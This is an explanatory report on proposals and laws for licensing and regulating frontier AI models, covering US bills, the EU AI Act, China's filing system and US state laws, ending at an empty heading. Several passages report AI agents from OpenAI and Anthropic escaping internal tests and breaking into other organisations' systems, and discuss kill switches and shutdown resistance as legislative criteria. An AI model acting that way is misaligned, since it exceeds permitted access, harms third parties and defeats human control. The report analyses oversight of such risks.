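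The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Democrats introduced in April 2019, would have regulated companies directly. To be covered, a company had to fall under the Federal Trade Commission's authority and meet at least one of three criteria: average revenue above $50 million a year, personal information on more than a million people or devices, or a trade in such information. It also had to have a "high-risk automated decision system", such as one that evaluated people's work, health or finances to make sensitive decisions about them.

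A company that met both conditions would have to assess a new system's design, training data, and risks to accuracy, fairness, privacy and security before using it. The company would have to deal with the problems it found, but it could keep the assessment private and use the system without the commission's consent. The bill could have exposed a biased hiring tool at a large employer, but it would have missed the same tool at a small employer that held little data. It also would not have covered models that made no decisions about people. Congress did not vote on the bill, and its sponsors introduced new versions in 2022 and 2023.

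### The European Commission's White Paper

The European Commission came closest to proposing prior approval, in a White Paper (a document that sets out policy plans for consultation) of 19 February 2020. It proposed strict requirements for "high-risk" AI. To count as high-risk, a system had to operate in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and the particular use also had to be risky. Hospital software that schedules appointments would therefore not normally qualify. AI used for recruitment or for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, would count as high-risk in any sector.

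Before a high-risk system went on sale in the EU, it would have to pass a "prior conformity assessment". The assessment could include testing, inspection or certification, and the assessors could check the algorithms and the data used to develop them. If the data was inadequate, the developer might have to retrain the system. For some products, the assessors might be private bodies designated by governments, as they already were for medical devices.

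A company that failed the assessment could not have lawfully sold its system for that use, so the assessment would have worked much like a licence to deploy. It would also have covered training, but only for systems with a high-risk use. Other models would have been exempt, however capable they were. In April 2021 the Commission turned the plan into a draft law, which eventually became the EU AI Act.

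### Would any of this have applied to GPT-2?

GPT-2 had no physical body, so the European register would not have covered it. It made no decisions about consumers, so OpenAI would not have had to assess it under the Algorithmic Accountability Act. It was not built for a use that the White Paper defined as high-risk. Scherer aimed strict liability mainly at commercial products, and OpenAI gave GPT-2 away, though the liability might have applied to a company that built a commercial product from the model.

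Tutt's proposed agency would have had the best chance of stopping the release of GPT-2. The model fits his description of a black box, and the agency could have required approval before OpenAI distributed it. OpenAI would then have had to show that GPT-2 was safe and effective for its intended use, although the model had no single intended use. Even this agency could not have acted until the model existed.

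### Why nobody legislated for a licence to build

No legislature voted on a licence to train general models in these years, so no defeated bill or recorded debate explains why none was adopted. The explanations have to come from what people said about regulating AI more generally, and some are much better documented than others.

The lack of an agreed definition of AI was a real concern, but it doesn't explain much about why no licence to build followed. Scherer found no widely accepted definition even among experts, the leading textbook offered eight, and the European Parliament asked for a common one. Yet Scherer also pointed out that the law defines imprecise terms all the time, and in 2018 Congress put a definition very like the one in the FUTURE of AI Act into a defence law. It was harder to separate the few powerful general models from everything else that a broad definition would catch.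 Training compute offered one way to do this, and in May 2018 OpenAI published estimates of the compute used to train leading systems, but none of these proposals used it to decide who needed permission.

Scherer also pointed out that AI research can be harder for regulators to see than a reactor, which needs a large site and workforce. The research can be "discreet", needing little visible infrastructure, and "diffuse", with the people involved far apart. His example was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code. On one day in April 2015, nine people made 19 changes to it, and their profiles placed some of them in Switzerland, France, the United States and India. He thought companies might also move their research abroad if the rules at home were too intrusive.

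However, Scherer doubted that the most advanced AI would be built this way. Large companies were already buying AI firms, and Google had paid $500 million for the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014. He wrote that governments and large corporations might be the only ones able to build strong AI for many years if computing power proved crucial, which it did. By 2019 an authority could easily have found the developers of the largest models, since most announced their work. It would have had much more trouble with copies, as the two students at Brown had shown.

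Fear of slowing innovation is the best-documented reason that no licence followed. In October 2016 the Obama White House reported that respondents to its consultation generally agreed that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at that time. A House of Lords committee reached a similar conclusion in April 2018, preferring to leave AI to existing regulators. The European Parliament wanted to exempt research, and the Trump administration told agencies to avoid needless rules. IEET's *Is effective regulation of AI possible*, a commentary on Scherer's article, also blamed the anti-government views of some leading developers. But fear of slowing innovation can't be the whole explanation, because it did not stop the FDA from requiring approval for diagnostic software.

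Etzioni made a related argument in 2017, that if the United States slowed its progress in AI, countries such as China would overtake it. Scherer cites an older version from the writer Vernor Vinge, who argued in the early 1990s that a law against human-level AI would only ensure that somebody else got it first. The European Parliament, though, saw foreign competition as a reason to regulate. Its resolution said that the United States, Japan, China and South Korea were considering rules for robotics or had begun to make them, and that the EU should act so that it would not have to live with standards set by others. The claim that the argument about China prevented a licence is a later interpretation, and a weak one, because there was no licensing bill to defeat.

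A better explanation is that the harms people could see came from particular uses. Tutt's examples were a photo service that labelled black people as gorillas, a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, and a quiz-playing computer that named Toronto as a US city. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Ducey, who had questioned Musk about premature regulation eight months earlier, suspended Uber's tests in the state within days. He was regulating a use after somebody had died, much as Congress had done with medicines in 1938. No general model had caused a comparable disaster by 2020. The examples date from the time, but the claim that they kept lawmakers' attention away from general models is an inference made with hindsight.

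Lawmakers also had little legal scholarship to draw on, so a legislator who wanted to license the training of models in 2019 would have had to invent most of the scheme. Scherer complained in 2016 of a "dearth of legal scholarship" on how to regulate AI. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) found that legal scholars had still contributed little to the debate about regulating AI as a technology, as opposed to its particular applications.

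## How would a licence for advanced models work?

In 2019, a legislator who wanted to license advanced AI had almost nothing to copy. In 2023 and 2024, researchers worked out in some detail who would have to apply, what evidence applicants would file and how a regulator could refuse a licence. Members of Congress have since proposed several controls on frontier models, but few of these would require a licence.

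### Permission to develop and permission to deploy

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose 24 authors included academics and staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, distinguished two kinds of licence. Under a licence to deploy, a developer could train any model but would need permission to release a frontier model widely. It would have to show that it met a set of safety standards, and it would keep the licence only while it continued to meet them. The FDA regulates medicines in much the same way.

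A licence to develop would apply before training. The model wouldn't exist yet, so the conditions would mostly concern the company. It might have to protect its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks of each new training run in advance.

Anderljung and colleagues thought a licence to deploy might not be enough for models that could cause large-scale harm. One reason was that a model could be stolen before release. Another was that companies use models internally, and pay people to test them, long before the public sees them, so there may be no clear moment when development ends. A company might also keep a model to itself and sell only what it invents with the model's help. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this argument, because a licence that covered only public release would not have applied to OpenAI's experimental agents.

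Licensing work at this stage has precedents. Anyone who builds an experimental aircraft in the United States needs a special certificate to fly it, even for tests. Most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, carry out security risk assessments and accept inspections.

A government could license either companies or individual models. A licensed company could train one model after another until the authority withdrew its licence, just as a licensed bank can make loans without applying for permission each time. If each model needed its own licence, the company would have to justify each one to the authority.

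Anderljung and colleagues thought a licence was justified only for the riskiest work, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and milder rules looked inadequate. They did not recommend licensing the models of 2023. They also feared that a government acting too early would lock in rules for a technology it did not yet understand.

### Applying to train a model

*Certified Safe* (2024) contains a much more detailed proposal, adapted from the FAA's process for certifying aircraft designs. Developers would need permission before training a model and again before deploying it. The regulator would be a hypothetical Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy, though any competent agency could do the job.

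Suppose a company plans a model with 1 trillion weights and wants to train it on 50 trillion tokens. By the standard estimate, this takes about

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

Under the scheme, a company would have to apply for a licence if training its model took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). The total includes fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a model after its main run. The regulator could also apply the scheme to a model slightly below the threshold, or to one with an unusual design. In 2024, no existing model had crossed the threshold.

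The company first reports how much compute it plans to use. It could avoid the process by lying, but *Certified Safe* argues that training on this scale costs too much to hide easily. A board of independent experts and officials then oversees the case and can reject the company's documents at each later stage, including the final certificate.

Next, the company applies for authorisation to train. It describes the model's design, the training data, the number of operations in each stage of training and how it plans to offer the finished product. It also names the data centres it will use, which must be secure enough for a model of that value. Security that stops ordinary criminals may be inadequate against a foreign intelligence service. Finally, it lists its safety measures, which must work even if the model turns out somewhat more capable than the company expects.

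The regulator would focus mainly on the company's forecast of how well its model will perform at each checkpoint, a copy saved during training that can be tested. The company would have to give a margin of error and explain its reasoning. The safety and security requirements would depend on this forecast, so a company would pay for protection it didn't need if the forecast was too high, and risk a forced pause if it was too low.

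This reliance on forecasts is one of the weaker parts of the scheme. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's error in guessing the next token will fall as training compute rises, but they are much worse at predicting when a model will acquire a particular skill. Anderljung and colleagues give unexpected dangerous abilities as a main reason for regulating frontier models. *Certified Safe* accepts that forecasts for novel models may need wide margins of error, but a precise forecast would be most useful for those models.

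### From training to a certificate

If the board is satisfied, the company can start training, and inspectors check that it follows the plan. When results at a checkpoint fall outside the predicted range, the company must revise its forecast and may have to tighten security. In an extreme case, the board can halt the run, for example if the model already matches the world's best models a third of the way through training.

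While the model trains, the regulator and the company agree on what the company must prove about the model before release. The FAA's equivalent requirements are very specific. For instance, an aircraft's emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA also adds special conditions for new kinds of design, and the Airbus A380 had 32. An AI regulator could do the same. If a model can browse the web by itself, the company might have to show that it obeys the files in which website owners say which pages automated visitors may access.

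But *Certified Safe* gives only a few examples of the requirements, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers on a test for social bias, and notes that a sufficient list would probably be longer than the nearly 60-page document itself. Writing these requirements is the hardest part of the job. The FDA could check IDx-DR's diagnoses against those of experts, but there is no comparably settled way to show that a general model won't help somebody build a weapon. A model might meet a set of very specific requirements and still be dangerous in a way nobody listed, but if the requirements are broad, it is hard to say what would count as passing. *Certified Safe* suggests that the regulator might lean towards broad principles at first and add specific rules as it gains experience.

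Once training ends, the company runs the agreed tests. It has to try to bring out the model's worst behaviour, using any method available to its future users. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, the testers must fine-tune it too. The regulator gets full access to the model, including the weights. It repeats a sample of the company's tests, possibly without revealing which ones, and can add private tests, so a company can't simply train its model to pass.

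A single test can't show that a model meets some of the broader requirements, so the company writes what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument that breaks a large claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. For example, the claim that a model won't help a novice make a pathogen might rest on separate claims about what information it contains, which questions it won't answer and how quickly the company would notice misuse.

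If the board isn't convinced, it can ask for more evidence or reject the model. The company can then change the model, which would mean repeating many of the tests, or propose a more limited release. A model that is too risky for the general public might still qualify for use by a small group of vetted customers.

### Conditions and withdrawal

A successful applicant receives a certificate that sets out where and how it may use the model. Any use the certificate doesn't cover is illegal, including use inside the company. The certificate can also require outside monitoring, secure data centres and a procedure for shutting the model down in an emergency. *Certified Safe* lists unauthorised internal use among the main enforcement problems, because a company could run an uncertified model in its own offices without outsiders noticing.

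The certificate has no fixed expiry date. The developer must keep testing the model as people discover new ways to get better performance from it, report incidents, accept inspections and tell the regulator when it plans to fine-tune the model to fix a safety problem. If the model turns out to be unsafe, the regulator can order a recall. For a model that runs only on the developer's servers, a recall means switching it off.

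A regulator may also need milder penalties, because it would hesitate to shut down a major product over a late report. Anderljung and colleagues suggest fines and publicly naming offenders. Financial regulators already do both, and can withdraw a bank's licence if the breach is serious enough.

*Certified Safe* would limit delays by having the regulator and the company plan the tests during training, which takes months anyway. It assumes that each developer releases a new model generation every one or two years, roughly the pace in 2024. The board would have less time for each application if developers released models more often or if many more companies crossed the threshold.

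### From Altman's testimony to California's SB 1047

In April 2023, Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told a Senate hearing that "we need a licensing regime" for AI. On 16 May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told another Senate hearing that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away. In written answers that *Certified Safe* quotes, he supported risk assessments before deployment and compared them with the licensing requirements of other high-risk industries. He had changed his position by May 2025, when he told a senator that a European-style system of prior approval would be disastrous.

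Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed licences in a framework they published in September 2023. An independent body would have issued them to companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To qualify, a company would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, overseeing its data and reporting incidents. The body could have audited applicants. The framework was a short outline and did not specify what standards a model had to meet.

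California's SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, got much further, passing the legislature in August 2024. It covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, as well as some expensive modified versions. Before training, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely and write a safety plan. It would also have had to publish the plan, with sensitive parts removed, and give a copy to the state's attorney general.

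SB 1047 would have imposed duties on developers before they trained an advanced model, but it was not a licence because no official had to approve the developer's plan or model. Before using or releasing the model, the developer itself would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have released the model. From 2026 it would also have needed an annual outside audit, and the attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the law.

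Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model and so would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. Both objections apply to any scheme that relies on compute alone, including the one in *Certified Safe*. They are weaker against a scheme that uses compute only to decide which models to examine more closely. California enacted a milder law, also by Wiener, in 2025.

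### The proposals before Congress

Four federal proposals show how widely the remedies differ. Only Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework resembles a licence, and it is not yet a bill.

| Proposal | Trigger | Timing | Power to refuse | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | More than 10^26 operations in training | Before release | None stated for poor test results, but release is illegal without taking part in testing | Compulsory testing |
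| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for companies with high revenue and AI spending | Registration before development; a public report by the time of release; audits every year or every six months | None in advance, but the Secretary of Commerce can suspend work that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Audits and a stop power |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Abilities that define superintelligence; also advanced AI development in general | A pause until a federal agency exists | No application to refuse, because the activity is banned | Ban and pause |
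| Jayapal's charter framework (October 2026) | Not yet in a bill | Not yet in a bill | A charter can normally be refused or revoked | Company licence, in outline |

Blumenthal and Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The Department of Energy would run a testing programme, and developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who deployed a covered model without doing so would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Like a licence, the bill would set requirements that a company must meet before releasing a model. But it gives the department no express power to block a model that does badly in the tests, so a company that had cooperated fully could still release it. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within about a year, and Congress could use that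 plan to create a licence.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is stricter than a licence, because nobody could apply for an exemption by presenting good evidence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the government had set up an agency to protect the public. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents had already got into another company's systems, so existing AI can meet at least one of these criteria. What happened after the pause would depend on the agency's powers,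 which might include licensing.

Jayapal's framework uses charters, which normally license a company rather than each of its products. A national bank in the United States, for example, can't open without a charter from a federal regulator, which can refuse to grant one. A bill would have to specify who needs an AI charter and the grounds for refusing one, and how strict the charter is would depend on both.

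### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has had the most bipartisan support. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Crowell & Moring date it to June, perhaps because the sponsors released an earlier draft that month as part of a much longer bill. That draft had different thresholds. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that it covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

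The sponsors' text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, sorts developers into three tiers. Any company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". A "large" one has, over three years, taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill focuses on a "handful of companies" and leaves start-ups alone. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so it could not extend the rules to a cheaper model that turned out to be dangerous.

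All frontier developers would have to publish a report on a new model by the time they deployed it. Large developers would also have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, pay for an independent audit every year, and register. Registration resembles a licence in that a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current statement on file, but the clause gives officials no grounds for rejecting a complete statement because they think a model is unsafe. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the company also pays a fee. The specific penalty for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day, or about $3.65 million a year, for a company that has by definition spent at least $1 billion on AI.

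The bill would license auditors rather than developers. A very large developer would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the auditor would report on whether the developer controlled its risks well enough for its models' expected benefits to outweigh them. The assessment would also cover models that the developer used only internally. The government could revoke an auditor's licence if its methods became outdated or models it had verified proved unsafe. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

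The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, internal use or deployment, but only if the catastrophic risk is present or impending. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of several listed ways, such as by helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

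The Secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if there was no time. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Orders would also cover modified versions of the model and, in most cases, later models trained largely on its outputs. A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who wilfully ignored one could be imprisoned for up to ten years.

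*Certified Safe* argues that a regulator with the power to recall a product is an approval regulator "in all but name", because companies won't release something they expect to have to withdraw. By that standard, the FRONTIER Act would come close to a licence. But the two systems differ when a model's safety is uncertain, which is an important difference because AI is hard to test. *Certified Safe* would make the company wait until it has convinced the board, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let it release the model unless the Secretary has grounds to act, and weak evidence of danger would not be enough.

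Some supporters think the stop power would come too late. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses "early, rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. The *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, published on 1 December, puts the margins at 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new members take their seats in January. Bills that the old Congress hasn't passed by then will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

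President Trump can veto any bill the new Congress passes. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. That favours bills with Republican support, and the FRONTIER Act's Republican support is now in some doubt. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the House could vote in December on a package that included the bill. By November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite.

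The July version would stop states from imposing their own rules on several subjects it covers, including audits and incident reports. Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also widen the duty to report incidents. Developers would face new audits and disclosure rules for work on recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build its own successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. None of the reported changes would let the government refuse a model in advance.

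Crowell & Moring describe other members' plans for the new Congress. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a process for testing and verifying models, led by the government's standards institute. Wiener wants independently verified safety standards, with fines for companies that breach them. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. It would also impose criminal penalties on employees who deploy "unauthorized systems". Khanna's bill would include a licence if an official could grant or withhold that authorisation.

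Democrats have not settled who in Congress will handle these bills. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own powers. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI.

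Voters clearly cared about AI, but it is less clear that they voted for licences. In one exit poll, 56 per cent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The question covered data centres as well as models, and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

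## What must a developer do by law today before training or releasing a model?

Suppose a company in San Francisco with $2 billion in annual revenue plans to train a general-purpose model using slightly more than 10^26 FLOP and offer it to the public around the world. As of December 2026, the company would not need permission from the EU, China, the United Kingdom or the United States to start training. It would have other duties before, during and after the training run, and it could not launch a public service in China until officials there had accepted its filing.

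### The European Union before training

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates AI systems by how they are used, but one chapter covers general-purpose models. According to the European Commission, that chapter took effect on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market have more time to comply. Under the Commission's guidance, *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language. Above 10^25 FLOP, a threshold now under review, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its unusual capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU.

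The company's model would exceed the higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, by a factor of ten. Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. In a 100-day training run at a steady rate, the model would pass the threshold on the tenth day, but the two weeks would probably start before training, because developers have to allocate computing power in advance, as Recital 112 notes (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

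In its notification, the company can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It doesn't have to delay training while the Commission considers the notification. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the model keeps its classification and the stricter duties apply. The Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk, including models below the threshold. A developer that disagrees with a designation must wait six months before asking for a reassessment.

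### The European Union at release and afterwards

*Article 53* in the Commission's text requires the company to document how it trained and tested the model, and to give a copy of this technical documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company must also give businesses that build the model into their own products enough information to understand the model's limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. As a foreign developer, it must appoint a representative in the EU before it puts the model on the market, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* (GPAI means general-purpose AI).

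Developers that publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The company would therefore have the same duties under Article 53 whether or not it published the weights.

*Article 55*, on the site artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds duties for models with systemic risk. The company must evaluate its model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

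Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while Meta refused. A signatory sends the AI Office a report on a model's risks, normally by the time it releases the model. The code sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. A company that doesn't sign must find another way to show the Commission that it complies. Companies don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, whether or not they sign.

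The Act regulates high-risk uses separately from general-purpose models, under rules that grew out of the White Paper's "prior conformity assessment". If the company sold its model as a recruitment tool, it would have to assess the tool before sale, though in most cases it could do the assessment itself. Employers using the tool would have their own duties, such as human oversight. The EU has postponed these rules for high-risk uses to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

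### Europe's enforcement powers

The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models in their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to models for evaluation and require a developer to reduce risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the company, 3 per cent would be $60 million.

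*Article 93* in the Commission's text also lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate", and a developer that refuses can be fined. On 11 September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

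So far the Commission has used only its mildest power, requesting information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One set covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor the use of their models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had not been discussing compliance informally with the AI Office.

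OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests about incidents in which their AI agents had got into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily but that the AI Office considered these insufficient. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both, perhaps that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies. It has not found a breach or fined anyone under these rules.

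The AI Office may also be too small for the job. In a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### Does the AI Act cover a model still in testing?

The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could determine how much of model development the EU AI Act covers. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. On that reading, the Act would not cover an agent that escapes during an internal test of an unreleased model, even if it does damage.

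However, under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins "at the start of the large pre-training run" (quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* concludes that the duties apply from that point on. The duty to assess risks from development would also make little sense if the law did not cover what happens before release.

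The two positions are compatible if a developer that intends to sell a model in the EU must manage its risks throughout, while a model that never leaves the laboratory is exempt. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* suggested a different test, saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources argued that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

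The official's test makes sense as policy, since an escaped agent can hurt people whether or not its developer has put it on sale, but it is awkward as law because the developer would not learn that the Act applied until its safeguards had failed. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the research exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. That might help the Commission, although neither developer meant to run such a test. No court has ruled on the question. The imagined company would be safest assuming that the duties apply from the first day of training.

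### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. A company that only develops a model, or uses it internally, is exempt, so the imagined company could train its model there without approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. If it intended to offer the model to the public later, it would have to train on lawfully obtained data, respect copyright and get consent to use personal information where the law requires it.

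Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators interpret this category very broadly, and a general-purpose chatbot would clearly qualify. The developer first tests its own model and submits the results to the regulator's provincial office, along with details of its training data and safeguards. Officials can ask for changes and test the model themselves before the national regulator decides whether to accept the filing.

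A technical standard from February 2024, which later became the basis for a national standard, describes these tests. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from content that undermines state power to discrimination and privacy violations. At least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The developer also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. On another 500 questions that it should answer, the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent, so a developer can't pass with a model that refuses everything.

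Chinese law officially treats this requirement as a filing, which is distinct from an administrative licence, but in practice it works much like a licence to deploy. Baidu, a Chinese internet company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, after the regulator had cleared it and several competitors. By the end of March 2025, the national regulator had accepted 346 generative AI services. Businesses that build a product on a model with an accepted filing usually go through a simpler local registration.

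China's review system shows that a government can review general-purpose models before release without stopping their development. It is weaker evidence that review would prevent a catastrophe, because most of the tests concern what a chatbot tells the public. A model could pass them and still be good at breaking into computer systems. Nearly all the applicants are Chinese, because American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China.

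### California, New York and other states

California's SB 53, a milder successor to the vetoed SB 1047, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained on more than 10^26 operations and has stricter rules for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law covers anyone who has begun to train such a model, so the imagined company would become a "large frontier developer" when it started training. It would then have to publish a safety framework and follow it.

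In the framework, the company must explain how it assesses catastrophic risks, decides whether its safeguards are good enough, protects unreleased weights against theft and manages risks from using the model internally. The company decides how much risk is too much, and the state can penalise it for failing to meet its own standard. This gives a careless developer an incentive to promise as little as possible, though anyone can read the framework and criticise it.

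The company must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it releases a new model. The report must describe the model's intended uses and restrictions, and summarise the company's assessment of catastrophic risk and any role outside evaluators played. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. It must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a sixtieth of the largest fine the company would face in the EU.

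A separate California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data since January 2026. Two other California bills, as introduced in 2025, would have gone further. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, and SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify models. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection from lawsuits, similar to Matthew Scherer's 2016 proposal.

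New York's RAISE Act covers the same group of large developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers have had to register since November 2026. They must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and help fund that office. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and must describe their safety measures "in detail". Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

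The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The developer would have judged the risk itself, as under SB 1047, but a court could have found that judgement wrong. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of the ban before she signed the bill that December. The signed law mostly requires developers to explain what they do about such risks.

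Illinois legislators have also taken up a frontier AI bill, SB 315. Since January 2026, Texas has banned developing or deploying an AI system with the aim of encouraging suicide, violence or crime. The ban applies to developers of any size, but it depends on intent, so it wouldn't affect a company whose model encouraged these things by accident.

### The federal reporting rule and the fight over state laws

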